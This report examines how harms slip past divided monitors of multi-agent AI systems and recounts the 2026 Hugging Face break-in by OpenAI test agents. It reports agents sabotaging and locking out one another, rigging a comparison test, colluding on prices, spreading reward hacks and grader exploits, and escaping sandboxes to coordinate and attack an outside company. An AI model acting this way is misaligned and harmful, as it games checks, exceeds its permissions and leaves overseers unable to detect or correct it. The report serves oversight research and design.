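# Harms that escape detection when different monitors watch different AI agents

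## What does it mean to divide the oversight of many AI agents?

Oversight of AI agents is divided when different people, teams, companies or public authorities each watch some of the agents at work in the same place. This is normal. A company's support department watches the agents that answer customers, its engineers watch the agents that write code, and suppliers watch their own agents that connect to the same systems. A harm can go undetected even when every watcher does the job correctly, because several agents produce it together and no single watcher sees enough of the signs to recognize it. Engineers and regulators met the same difficulty long before AI, in computer networks, power grids and banking.

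### Agents, swarms, monitors and overseers

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that plans and acts over many steps with tools such as a command line, a web browser or a payment account. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop in which it plans how to make progress, acts on its surroundings, observes the outcome and starts again. The loop lets an agent change its approach when a step fails, but it also means the agent keeps altering surroundings in which other agents may be working.

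A swarm is a group of many agents working at the same time in a shared environment. Software developers often use the word more narrowly. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) applies it to coordinated teams in which a lead agent hands tasks to specialised teammates. The wider sense is more useful for oversight because agents can affect one another without a common plan. Reid and colleagues treat two agents as part of one system if either can affect what the other does or knows, so a folder that both read and write is enough. Some swarms form without being designed. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) recounts how agents belonging to OpenAI coordinated through channels that nobody had intended when they broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026.

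A monitor is software that reads records of what agents do and raises alarms. Developers now commonly use a language model as the monitor, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The model reviews an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. AISI's companion *Technical primer* (2026) describes the aim of monitoring as catching mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved, early enough for an automatic safeguard or a human reviewer to step in.

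An overseer is the person, team, company or authority that is responsible for a set of agents and can act on alarms about them. Reid and colleagues likewise include the ability to act, describing oversight as keeping agents' activity visible so that the people responsible can interpret it and intervene.

### How common many-agent deployment is

AI agents are now common in large companies. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's yearly survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The survey counts agents of every kind and gives no separate figure for those that work alongside one another.

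The evidence on that narrower question is thinner and comes from interviews and product launches. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, banks and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that few organisations connected agents on purpose, except in software development. But agents serving different employees did encounter one another in shared documents, calendars and codebases. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published in August 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, likewise described true multi-agent systems as still "in their infancy".

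More products that bring different people's agents together appeared in the autumn. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) lists several: a DoorDash tool that lets several agents fill one group order, Slack channels where agents from different makers work beside a human team, and OpenAI's personal agents, which share a space with the user's colleagues. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents at Anthropic that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Planned swarms of that size remain rare and are probably much less common than unplanned ones, in which agents with different users happen to share a resource, though nobody has counted the unplanned ones.

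### Why one overseer rarely watches everything

The most obvious reason to divide oversight is volume. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) write in *Transect* that a single test of a network of agents can produce hundreds of pages of output. One evaluation they analysed produced almost 13 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. People cope badly with such quantities. Reid and colleagues describe reviewers who come to over-trust automated output, tire of repeated approval requests and end up approving by reflex. Software reads faster, but a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and reading everything costs money.

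Oversight is divided further when monitors specialise in particular kinds of harm. According to Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, the company runs dedicated classifiers alongside the model to detect possible misuse in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. Classifiers trained for those areas would not be expected to flag an overloaded server or a duplicated purchase order.

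Confidentiality is another reason to divide oversight. An agent that handles several clients' data can reveal one client's information in work for another, so Reid and colleagues suggest a separate working context for each client and each task. A firm that follows this advice has the same reason to keep the agents' logs separate, and if it does, there may be no one who can read them all.

Ownership and law set harder limits on oversight. A company can record and stop its own agents but not a supplier's, and the supplier may regard its logs as trade secrets. Reid and colleagues therefore sort deployments into three tiers by how much governance their agents share. Statutes confine a public authority's powers to a subject or a territory.

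These are mostly good reasons. A single overseer with access to every record would be slow and expensive, and would itself be a privacy risk.

### Where the lines usually run

The finest division of oversight is by single action. In the Fermat experiment, Martin and colleagues had a classifier check every shell command and file edit before it ran. Checking then makes it possible to block a dangerous command before it does damage, but the classifier must judge the command before its later consequences and other agents' responses exist. An offline monitor also reviewed the team's actions.

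A coarser way to divide oversight is by agent. The monitor receives everything that one agent did from start to finish, which Anderson calls the agent's trajectory, and checks it for problems. Every current monitoring protocol that Anderson knows of works this way. Developers first built the method for agents that work alone, and it suits them.

Companies often divide oversight by department or by software. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports survey results from the technology outlet VentureBeat showing that the median enterprise runs three orchestration platforms, which launch agents and coordinate their work, at once. Buyers keep several partly because they do not fully trust any one vendor. If each platform keeps its own logs, a company with three platforms has its records split three ways before it assigns any monitors.

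When agents from different companies deal with each other, each company logs its own agents. If a buyer's purchasing agent strikes a bad bargain with a seller's agent, the record of what happened is split between the two companies. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can combine the two parts unless the companies have set up common identities and a trusted log beforehand.

The broadest division is by legal authority. An agent that books medical appointments across a border may fall under a health regulator in one country and a data-protection authority in the other, each required to examine part of what the agent does.

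Real deployments have several layers of these divisions. A regulator supervises a company, the company has teams, and each team has a monitor for every agent. A boundary exists wherever the responsibilities of two overseers meet, and this report is about harms that cross those boundaries.

### Scope and view

An overseer's scope is the set of agents, channels or resources the overseer is responsible for. A monitor's view is the information that reaches it. People easily confuse the two because an organisation chart shows only scopes.

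*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) formally defines the difference. It describes a deployment of agents A₁ to Aₚ, each of which leaves a trace, a time-ordered record of its messages and actions. If one deployer controls all p agents, the widest possible view merges all the traces into a single timeline, where every message between two agents appears twice, once as sent and once as received. If the deployer controls only some of the agents, the others are black boxes. The record includes their messages to the deployer's agents but not their reasoning or their dealings with third parties.

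A deployer with full control over the agents may still give a monitor a narrow view of them. It could show the monitor the merged timeline, one agent's trace, or one message at a time, and the scope of its control would be the same in all three cases. A monitor that sees only one agent's trace can miss a harm that is clear only from the whole swarm's activity, just as a monitor that sees only one message can miss a harm that is clear only from the whole of a long conversation.

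A company can therefore put two teams under one manager without improving detection, if the monitors still receive the same information as before. A monitor's view can also extend beyond its scope. For example, a technician's screen may show the traffic of agents that someone else is responsible for.

### A harm with no faulty part

For example, divided oversight could fail at a company whose shared database can serve 100 requests a second. Ten teams run agents that use the database. Each team has its own monitor, which receives that team's traffic and raises an alarm if the team's agents send more than 20 requests a second.

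One morning every team's agents send 15 requests a second. This is below each monitor's limit of 20, so each monitor correctly raises no alarm. But the total is 10 × 15 = 150 requests a second, 50% more than the database can serve, and the database fails.

Every request in this story had a legitimate purpose, no agent broke a rule, and no monitor malfunctioned. The failure is an interaction harm, meaning a harm that results from what several agents do together and not from any one agent's conduct alone. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) defines a closely related notion, "emergent systemic risk", by three conditions: tests of a single model cannot reveal it, it arises from the structure and dynamics of interaction, and it reduces safety, reliability or accountability for the system as a whole. The framework is conceptual, with experimental validation left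 to later work, but the database failure fits all three conditions. It also fits what Reid and colleagues call diffuse causation, in which an investigator with complete records still finds no decisive step because many reasonable actions together caused the damage.

An interaction harm can be predictable. Anyone who had the ten teams' figures that morning could have predicted the failure by adding them up. Some writers, however, stress how hard such harms are to foresee. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) uses "unruly swarms" to mean populations of agents whose interactions nobody can predict by aligning each agent separately.

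Agents do overload shared resources in practice. Before Martin and colleagues gave each agent its own machine, they tried running the agents together on one, which ran out of memory, disk space or processor time at about 100 agents. More than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart. In an experiment by Anthropic, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means to coordinate. They set up programs that polled the system 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Neither account concerns divided monitors, so they support only the part of the example about overload.

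### Three kinds of gap

When an interaction harm goes undetected or unstopped, we can distinguish three kinds of gap by asking what someone would have learned from seeing all the monitors' views together. Small changes to the database example can illustrate each kind.

- **Coverage gap.** The evidence of the harm lies in no monitor's view. *Example:* ten monitored teams send 9 requests a second each, and an eleventh team, which has no monitor, adds the 15 that overload the database.
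- **Split evidence.** The evidence lies in several views, none of which is enough by itself. *Example:* ten monitors each register a harmless 15 requests a second, and nobody adds the figures up.
- **Responsibility gap.** An overseer has the evidence, but nobody who has it is charged with acting on it or able to. *Example:* a technician's screen displays the total of 150, but the technician may not slow down any team's agents.

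If one view contained enough evidence, and the overseer who received it had both the duty and the power to act, then a failure to respond is an ordinary failure of that monitor or overseer and not a result of dividing the work. The three gaps also need different repairs. Adding a monitor closes a coverage gap. When evidence is split, the existing monitors must share information, or someone must measure the total directly. A responsibility gap closes only when someone receives the authority to act, however much information is available.

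Coverage gaps can open while a system is running. If a monitor stalls or drops out of contact, its agents keep working with nobody watching. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard by which agents and their monitors report their own condition, would treat this silence as an event that requires a response, such as confining the agents to an isolated environment until the monitor returns. Reid and colleagues describe a similar gap that opens when someone shuts down a supervising agent and the agents it launched keep running unnoticed.

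When evidence is split among monitors, the problem is harder to notice because every monitor is present and working. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical customer-service operation with 45 agents and three monitoring systems. Groups of agents keep passing around cases that are partly technical and partly about billing, and each hand-off looks routine in each system's records. Combined records would show that single agents resolve 67% of cases, when the designers expected 85%, and that 18% circulate among several agents. The figures are invented, but this could happen without unusual conditions, because each system records only part of a case's route and the circling is visible only in the whole route.

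The survey evidence for the responsibility gap is indirect. Plumb reports that 21% of enterprises cannot stop a runaway agent's spending in real time. Some may lack the figures, since the same survey found that companies struggle to track what their agents spend. Others may see the spending but be unable to stop it. Reid and colleagues recommend that human reviewers have the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, withdraw access to tools and reverse actions that have not yet taken effect. Management can grant those powers within its own company, but a reviewer whose evidence points to another company's agents needs that company's agreement.

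## How can agents cause harm together when each one passes its own monitor?

Agents that each pass their own monitor can still cause harm together in at least five ways. Small loads can add up, instructions can conflict, agents can adapt to one another, harmless answers can combine to reveal a secret, and bad conduct can spread by imitation. Experiments have produced all five, and there is also evidence from a real market that agents adapt to one another. The cases differ a good deal in how much a monitor watching a single agent could have noticed.

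*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, states that good behaviour by a system's components does not always produce good behaviour by the whole, so someone has to assess the effects of the whole system. Anderson applies this to safety. A group of agents may lack the safe properties of its members, and it may have dangerous capabilities that none of them has.

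One way to separate true interaction harms from ordinary monitoring failures is to suppose that each agent's monitor reads everything its agent does and judges it flawlessly by that agent's rules. If one of these monitors would flag an act, and stopping that act would prevent the harm, a better monitor in the same place would have been enough. If none would flag anything, the harm is a true interaction harm.

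### Small loads that add up

In the overloaded database example, ten teams each kept to their own limit, but their total use still exceeded what the database could serve. This kind of overload happens when agents are busy at the same time, which is unusually likely when they are built on the same model. Anthropic calls its agents "low variance", meaning that they often act alike where people would not. When 30 agents started work on a game together, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents were free to build anything impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program, although they could have talked to each other first. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different makers and different information, but still to resemble one another more than people do.

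Similar agents can overload a shared resource more often because their loads tend to rise and fall together. Suppose each of the ten teams sends the database an average of 8 requests a second, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far a quantity typically strays from its average) of 3. The total averages 80 requests a second, and the database can serve 100. Suppose also that the total follows a bell curve. If the teams' loads vary independently, their ups and downs partly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of 3 × √10 ≈ 9.5. The limit is then about 2.1 standard deviations above the average, and the total passes it about 2% of the time. If the loads rise and fall together, the total has a standard deviation of 3 × 10 = 30. The limit is then only 0.67 standard deviations above the average, and the total passes it about 25% of the time.

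No team's monitor could tell these two situations apart, because in both its own team averages 8 requests a second and almost never reaches the alarm level of 20. The danger comes from the correlation between teams, which nobody can measure without figures from at least two of them. This is a pure case of split evidence, and there are proofs that separate monitors are equally unable to detect other harms.

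Anthropic's job-queue experiment is a weaker example of agents causing harm together while each passes its own monitor. The agents collectively congested the queue, and in one run the system accepted only about one request in 20,500. But each agent polled 30 times a second, or 108,000 times an hour, and that figure would appear in its own log. A monitor with an ordinary limit on repeated requests would have raised an alarm without any information about the other agents.

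The harder problem is choosing the rate limit. One agent that polls 30 times a second may do no damage on a quiet system, but a monitor that sees only that agent cannot determine what polling rate the system could handle if every agent used it.

### Instructions that conflict

Suppose one team tells its agent to keep the software on a server up to date, and another team tells its agent to keep the same software at the older version that the accounting program needs. The updating agent upgrades the server every night, and the accounting agent restores the old version every morning. Each agent's log contains one routine, authorised change a day. Neither instruction is wrong by itself, and a monitor that has access to only one of them cannot detect the conflict. At most, it might detect that its agent keeps repeating the same job.

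Anthropic tested a harsher version, inspired by behaviour it had seen in real deployments. It told three copies of the same Claude model to migrate a shared backend, the part of a program that runs on a server, from Python to three different languages, one per agent. At first, no agent knew that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs with each model it tested.

The agents quickly took one another's work for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. Anthropic sorted the runs by whether the conflict ended by force (one agent locked the others out), by passivity (all but one gave up), by truce (all of them agreed on a way to stop), or not at all. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the earlier models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. But the more capable Mythos-class models still often locked the other agents out before making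 peace.

A good monitor watching a single agent would have caught the sabotage. When an agent locks a colleague out of a server, its own log records this, and few overseers would permit it whatever the provocation. The sabotage was therefore individual misconduct, even though no one could tell from a single log what set it off. The harm that came from interaction was the initial conflict between three authorised migrations that could not all succeed.

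Some of the peaceful endings might have been harder to catch. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. In one, the agents working in Go and TypeScript conceded to the agent working in Rust and abandoned their users' instructions. A monitor looking for sabotage would find only courteous negotiation in those logs. Yet two of the three users did not get what they asked for, and nobody with authority over the backend had chosen the language. The Rust agent had also looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and its monitor could learn this only by reading the agent's reasoning.

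In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. Such a request can bring the split evidence together, because all three overseers may then learn that their instructions clash. But if none of them has the authority to choose a language for the other two, a responsibility gap remains.

### Prices that adapt to each other

Sellers' software can follow its instructions exactly while buyers pay more than they would under real competition. Anthropic demonstrated this in a simulated Bertrand game, a market where sellers of the same product compete on price. Economic theory predicts that, in the simplest form of the game, sellers undercut one another until the price falls to cost. Three to eight agents took part, each with the same wholesale price and each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began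 colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents used a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

With the private channel, a local monitor could catch the price fixing because the agent that proposed it did so explicitly in its messages. Without the channel, each agent only read public prices and set its own, as honest shopkeepers do. Equal prices are weak evidence of collusion, because strong competition also pushes sellers of the same product to the same price. Knowing how far the shared price stayed above cost would help distinguish the two, but Anthropic's account does not give the price levels.

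Petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, provide evidence from a real market. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, compared stations that adopted the software with stations that did not. They had no public list of adopters, so they had to infer them from abrupt changes in each station's pricing. Two of the four researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in a shorter article with the same main title. The team measured how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed abruptly within four weeks, and about 20% of stations met that test.

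Stations that buy such software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To account for this, the team used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a proxy for a decision by the brand's headquarters. Such a decision makes each station more likely to adopt the software, whatever its own circumstances.

Assad and colleagues report that the software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it.

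The size of the increase depends on the version of the study. A 2020 working paper by Assad and the same colleagues put it at 9% for stations with competitors and 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted. If only one of the two adopted, margins in that market did not change. Clark and Ershov, summarising the version accepted by the *Journal of Political Economy*, give about 15% on average and almost 40% in two- and three-station markets where all stations adopted. The older figures still circulate, for instance in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), but the later ones should replace them.

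Clark and Ershov also describe a change in behaviour that could explain the increase. Where every station had the software, stations became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut. Their response to price rises did not change.

Quick price cuts can keep prices high because a rival that matches a cut quickly removes most of the gain from cutting first. For example, two fuel stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents a litre, so each earns €100. One lowers its margin to 8 cents and attracts all the customers. It now earns 2,000 × €0.08 = €160 a day, until the rival matches the cut and each station earns €80. If the rival takes a whole day to react, the station that cut first gains €60, and the cut may be worth making. If the rival's software reacts within ten minutes, the gain is about 40 cents, and the station then earns €20 a day less for as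 long as the lower price lasts. Neither station then has a reason to cut its price, so drivers keep paying the higher one.

A monitor at one station would see the station quickly cut prices in response to a competitor's cuts, which looks like strong competition. The increase in margins shows up only when someone compares many markets before and after stations adopt the software, so the evidence is split across monitors. The two-station market also comes close to a textbook interaction harm, because margins rise only when both stations use the software.

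The result calls for some caution because the team inferred which stations had adopted the software, and Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any company. The team also could not tell which program a station used. Harrington (2024) writes that many German stations adopted software from one outside developer, a2i Systems. If competing stations ran the same program, part of the effect may come from its design rather than from separate programs adapting to each other. In that case, the developer may also have held in one place the evidence that each station's monitor lacked.

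Better information would not be enough to stop this harm. A station's own overseer has little reason to object to higher margins. A competition authority does have a reason, and German stations must disclose their prices. But Clark and Ershov point out that most countries' competition laws would not forbid a company from adopting pricing software on its own initiative. Enforcement has focused on explicit communication between competitors, which may not occur here. Even an authority with all the evidence could therefore be unable to hold anyone responsible.

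### Harmless answers that reveal a secret together

Answers that are harmless individually can reveal something private when combined. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives the example of a company with three agents. One can match customer numbers to names, another has the purchase records, and the third has insurance claims. A customer called John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition. Together, the agents' answers suggest that he is checking himself for heart trouble, which no single answer reveals.

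Patil and colleagues write the secret as s* = g(S), where S is everything the questioner has gathered, including what it knew at the start, and g is how it combines those pieces. The secret does not appear in any one agent's data, so a check that compares a single answer with the data behind it finds nothing wrong. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, calls this kind of leak "composition" and judges it the kind most specific to agents and least addressed by controls that check one step at a time.

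To measure the problem, Patil and colleagues built a balanced set of 119 invented scenarios. In some, the agents' combined answers revealed something sensitive, and in others they were harmless and useful. The questioning agent already had a correct plan of what to ask. The agents that held the data used one of three language models and one of six defences. In the table, the first number in each pair is the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the questioning agent failed to learn the secret, and the second is the percentage of harmless scenarios in which it got the right answer.

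| Defence | What each data-holding agent relies on | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | Its own data | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Sensitive list | Also a list of combinations to protect | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| List and history | Also the earlier questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Theory of mind | Also an estimate of what the questioner knows | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
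| Self-voting | List and history, with several votes by the same agent, any one of which can block | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Collaborative voting | List and all agents' histories, with votes by all agents, any one of which can block | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

With Qwen and Gemini, plain reasoning averaged 50% across the two measures. An agent that answered every question, or refused every question, would get the same average, so reasoning about their own data barely helped agents distinguish the two kinds of scenario.

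Agents working alone could protect secrets well, but they did it by becoming more cautious about everything. With Qwen, self-voting blocked 97.1% of the sensitive scenarios but let only 57.4% of the harmless ones succeed. Collaborative voting, in which the agents shared their question histories but not their underlying data, blocked somewhat fewer sensitive scenarios and let 70.2% of the harmless ones succeed. This trade-off is to be expected when evidence is split, because whether a question is dangerous depends on what other agents have already answered. An agent that does not know what they have answered can protect secrets only by refusing more often.

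The advantage of sharing was smaller with the strongest model, GPT-5, which averaged 78.0% across the two measures with the list and the question history and 77.2% with collaborative voting. No defence did well on the strictest measure, which counted a pair of scenarios as a success only if the harmless query worked and the matching sensitive one failed. The best result was 61.8%, for collaborative voting with Gemini.

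Real leaks may be rarer than these figures suggest, because the data were synthetic and the questioner did not have to work out a plan. Every defence except plain reasoning also used a list of sensitive combinations, which a real company might lack because writing one requires knowing what all the agents hold.

Patil and colleagues treat the questioner as an adversary, but an agent compiling an ordinary customer report could combine the same records by accident. Its log would contain every answer, so a good monitor of that agent could spot the leak, and this would not be a true interaction harm. The company's evidence is split across its agents' logs when the questioner belongs to an outsider whose log the company cannot read. The evidence is also split when several agents each add one harmless line to a shared document, because no agent's log contains the whole secret, although anyone who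 opens the document can work it out.

### Conduct that spreads

Agents also learn bad behavior from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence, reporting 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed, and the instructions forbade any trick to get past it. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

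When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat was enough to raise cheating from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the record did not mark any submission as accepted. The cheating rate rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

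Most of what these numbers measure is not interaction harm in the strict sense. Every agent that cheated broke an explicit rule, and the evidence was in the code it submitted. The automatic check accepted the cheats because it looked only at whether the code passed the visible tests, so it was a poor monitor rather than a good one with too narrow a view. When Vaid replaced it with a reviewer that read the code, the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The reviewer and workers ran on the same model, which Anderson advises against because their failures may coincide, but this did not make the reviewer lenient here.

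Even so, catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. In the same experiment, 59 of the 172 workers (34%) cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labeled as rejected by the reviewer. A reviewer that can reject work but not remove it from the shared record leaves part of a responsibility gap, because other agents can still read the bad example it identified. Vaid did not test whether removal would help, but adding a line saying that an audit had overturned an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

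A monitor that sees only one agent also cannot tell whether a cheat is an isolated lapse or was copied from another agent, and the two call for different responses. To distinguish them, someone has to compare several agents' records and know what each agent had read before it acted. Each monitor can see its own agent's violations, but the evidence that they are spreading is split across monitors.

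Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. On a second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating in the networks reached 30% without warnings from honest agents and 12% with them, but the warnings worked much less well after a cheat had been accepted. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Anderson cites Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who found that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents is easy to mitigate for now, but Anderson suspects this may be partly because realistic spread is hard to simulate.

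A cheat can also start without a researcher planting it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents at Google DeepMind that were writing computer-checked mathematical proofs. One of them found a flaw in the grader. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents that went there to learn good technique found fraudulent proofs, and the agents soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems. Here too, a better grader would have caught the first false proof before it reached the shared library.

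Harm from imitation is a true interaction harm when the copied act is permitted. Suppose agents learn from a shared file of tips to rerun every test after each small edit. Each agent's monitor would see careful work, but together the agents would send the test servers far more traffic than anyone had planned for. Vaid's experiments do not cover this case, because every act that spread in them broke the rules.

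## What did OpenAI's overseers see before its agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had noticed signs of trouble three times in the previous seven weeks, but nobody connected them in time. Divided oversight explains much of that delay, but it explains less well why OpenAI didn't catch the agents in the first place, because monitors that could have flagged many of them individually were not running.

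Most of what is known about who saw what comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026, after the security firm CrowdStrike helped check the key findings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, adds some details. The dates are probably reliable because computer logs record most of them. OpenAI's account largely omits the reasons for people's decisions, as Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*.

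### How isolated agents began to cooperate

OpenAI gave each agent its own isolated virtual computer, called a sandbox. In most tests the agents were not supposed to communicate, but many of them downloaded software from the same internal store, Artifactory. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note in the store asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became an unplanned message board.

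Two outside groups later investigated the board's busiest period: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

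The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use one particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden code. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents had already worked out the hidden codes another way, but they believed the scoring software would reject codes obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. But OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its code, so the attack gained them nothing.

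Limits on METR's investigation make its findings less conclusive. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period they could examine (26 June to 13 July) and could remove non-public information from the published text. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. The investigators had transcripts from about 1,300 agents, nearly all dated 7 July or later. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse them. Agents running on the same model had joined the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model misled the investigators.

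The agreed scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's own investigation. METR's evidence therefore covers what the agents did and cannot confirm OpenAI's account of what its staff knew. METR cites an AISI report as evidence that other agents have also coordinated across separate test runs through improvised message boards.

### What staff noticed in May and June

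On 26 May, agents found a way to reach the internet from an environment where OpenAI had blocked it. Around the same time, an internal team noticed some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI does not name the team or say whom the team told. A month later, agents were still exchanging messages through the store.

This looks like a responsibility gap. The team had evidence that agents were crossing a boundary, but apparently nobody had given it the job of stopping them or telling someone who could. OpenAI concedes that weaknesses in how it "responded to and escalated" early warnings contributed to the incident. However, if the team had the duty and power to act, this was an ordinary failure by the team.

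The next warning came on 27 June, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the package store. A security tool flagged unusual scanning of the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the store to leave each other messages and to get into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

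This was probably OpenAI's best chance to prevent the break-in, which happened two weeks later. Divided oversight doesn't obviously explain why OpenAI missed this chance, because the same responders could see the alarm, the message board and the run responsible. If they could have stopped the run, they had enough evidence to do so and made an error of judgement. Network scanning may also have seemed normal in a test of hacking ability.

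Two unknowns could change that conclusion. The responders may not have heard about the internal team's observations in May, which would have shown that the behaviour was not confined to one run. If they hadn't, the evidence was partly split between the two groups. OpenAI also writes that the responders "advised" against stopping, so someone else may have had the final decision.

### The outage and the repair

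The agents sent the store so much traffic that it failed late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and this time found that an intruder had administrator control of it. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known route to administrator rights. On 6 July they brought a rebuilt store online and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. The hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July.

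The repair addressed a software flaw but not the cooperation between agents in separate runs, which did not depend on that flaw. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at this point about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. But the internal team in May and the responders of 27 June had both identified the board.

This is the clearest case of evidence being split between people inside OpenAI. Some staff knew that agents were cooperating, and others knew that someone had taken over a shared service. The leaders handling the repair apparently knew only about the takeover. If they had known both facts, they would have had reason to ask whether agents would cooperate again in the next round of tests.

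Rebuilding the store also happened to erase the board from the live system, although responders had kept the old storage. Agents reached the internet again early on 8 July and had started a new board by that afternoon.

OpenAI continued to treat the agents' behaviour as a security matter after this repair. It writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in itself "primarily as a security issue" and only later as a case of models using unacceptable means to solve hard tasks. A security team that sees a flaw will fix it, but someone else has to decide whether the agents should be running at all, and OpenAI had not clearly settled who that was.

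### The break-in as each company saw it

On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them on the board. The next day, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by 12 July they had administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers who were running the evaluation. OpenAI had monitors that read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but they covered many training runs and most internal coding work, not these evaluations. The three alerts that OpenAI describes, in June and July, all came from tools that watch computers and networks, not from monitors that read what the agents were thinking or telling one another.

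OpenAI's overseers did not knowingly end the attack either. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents on the board, including its main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but could not identify it, and OpenAI's account mentions no decision to stop them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

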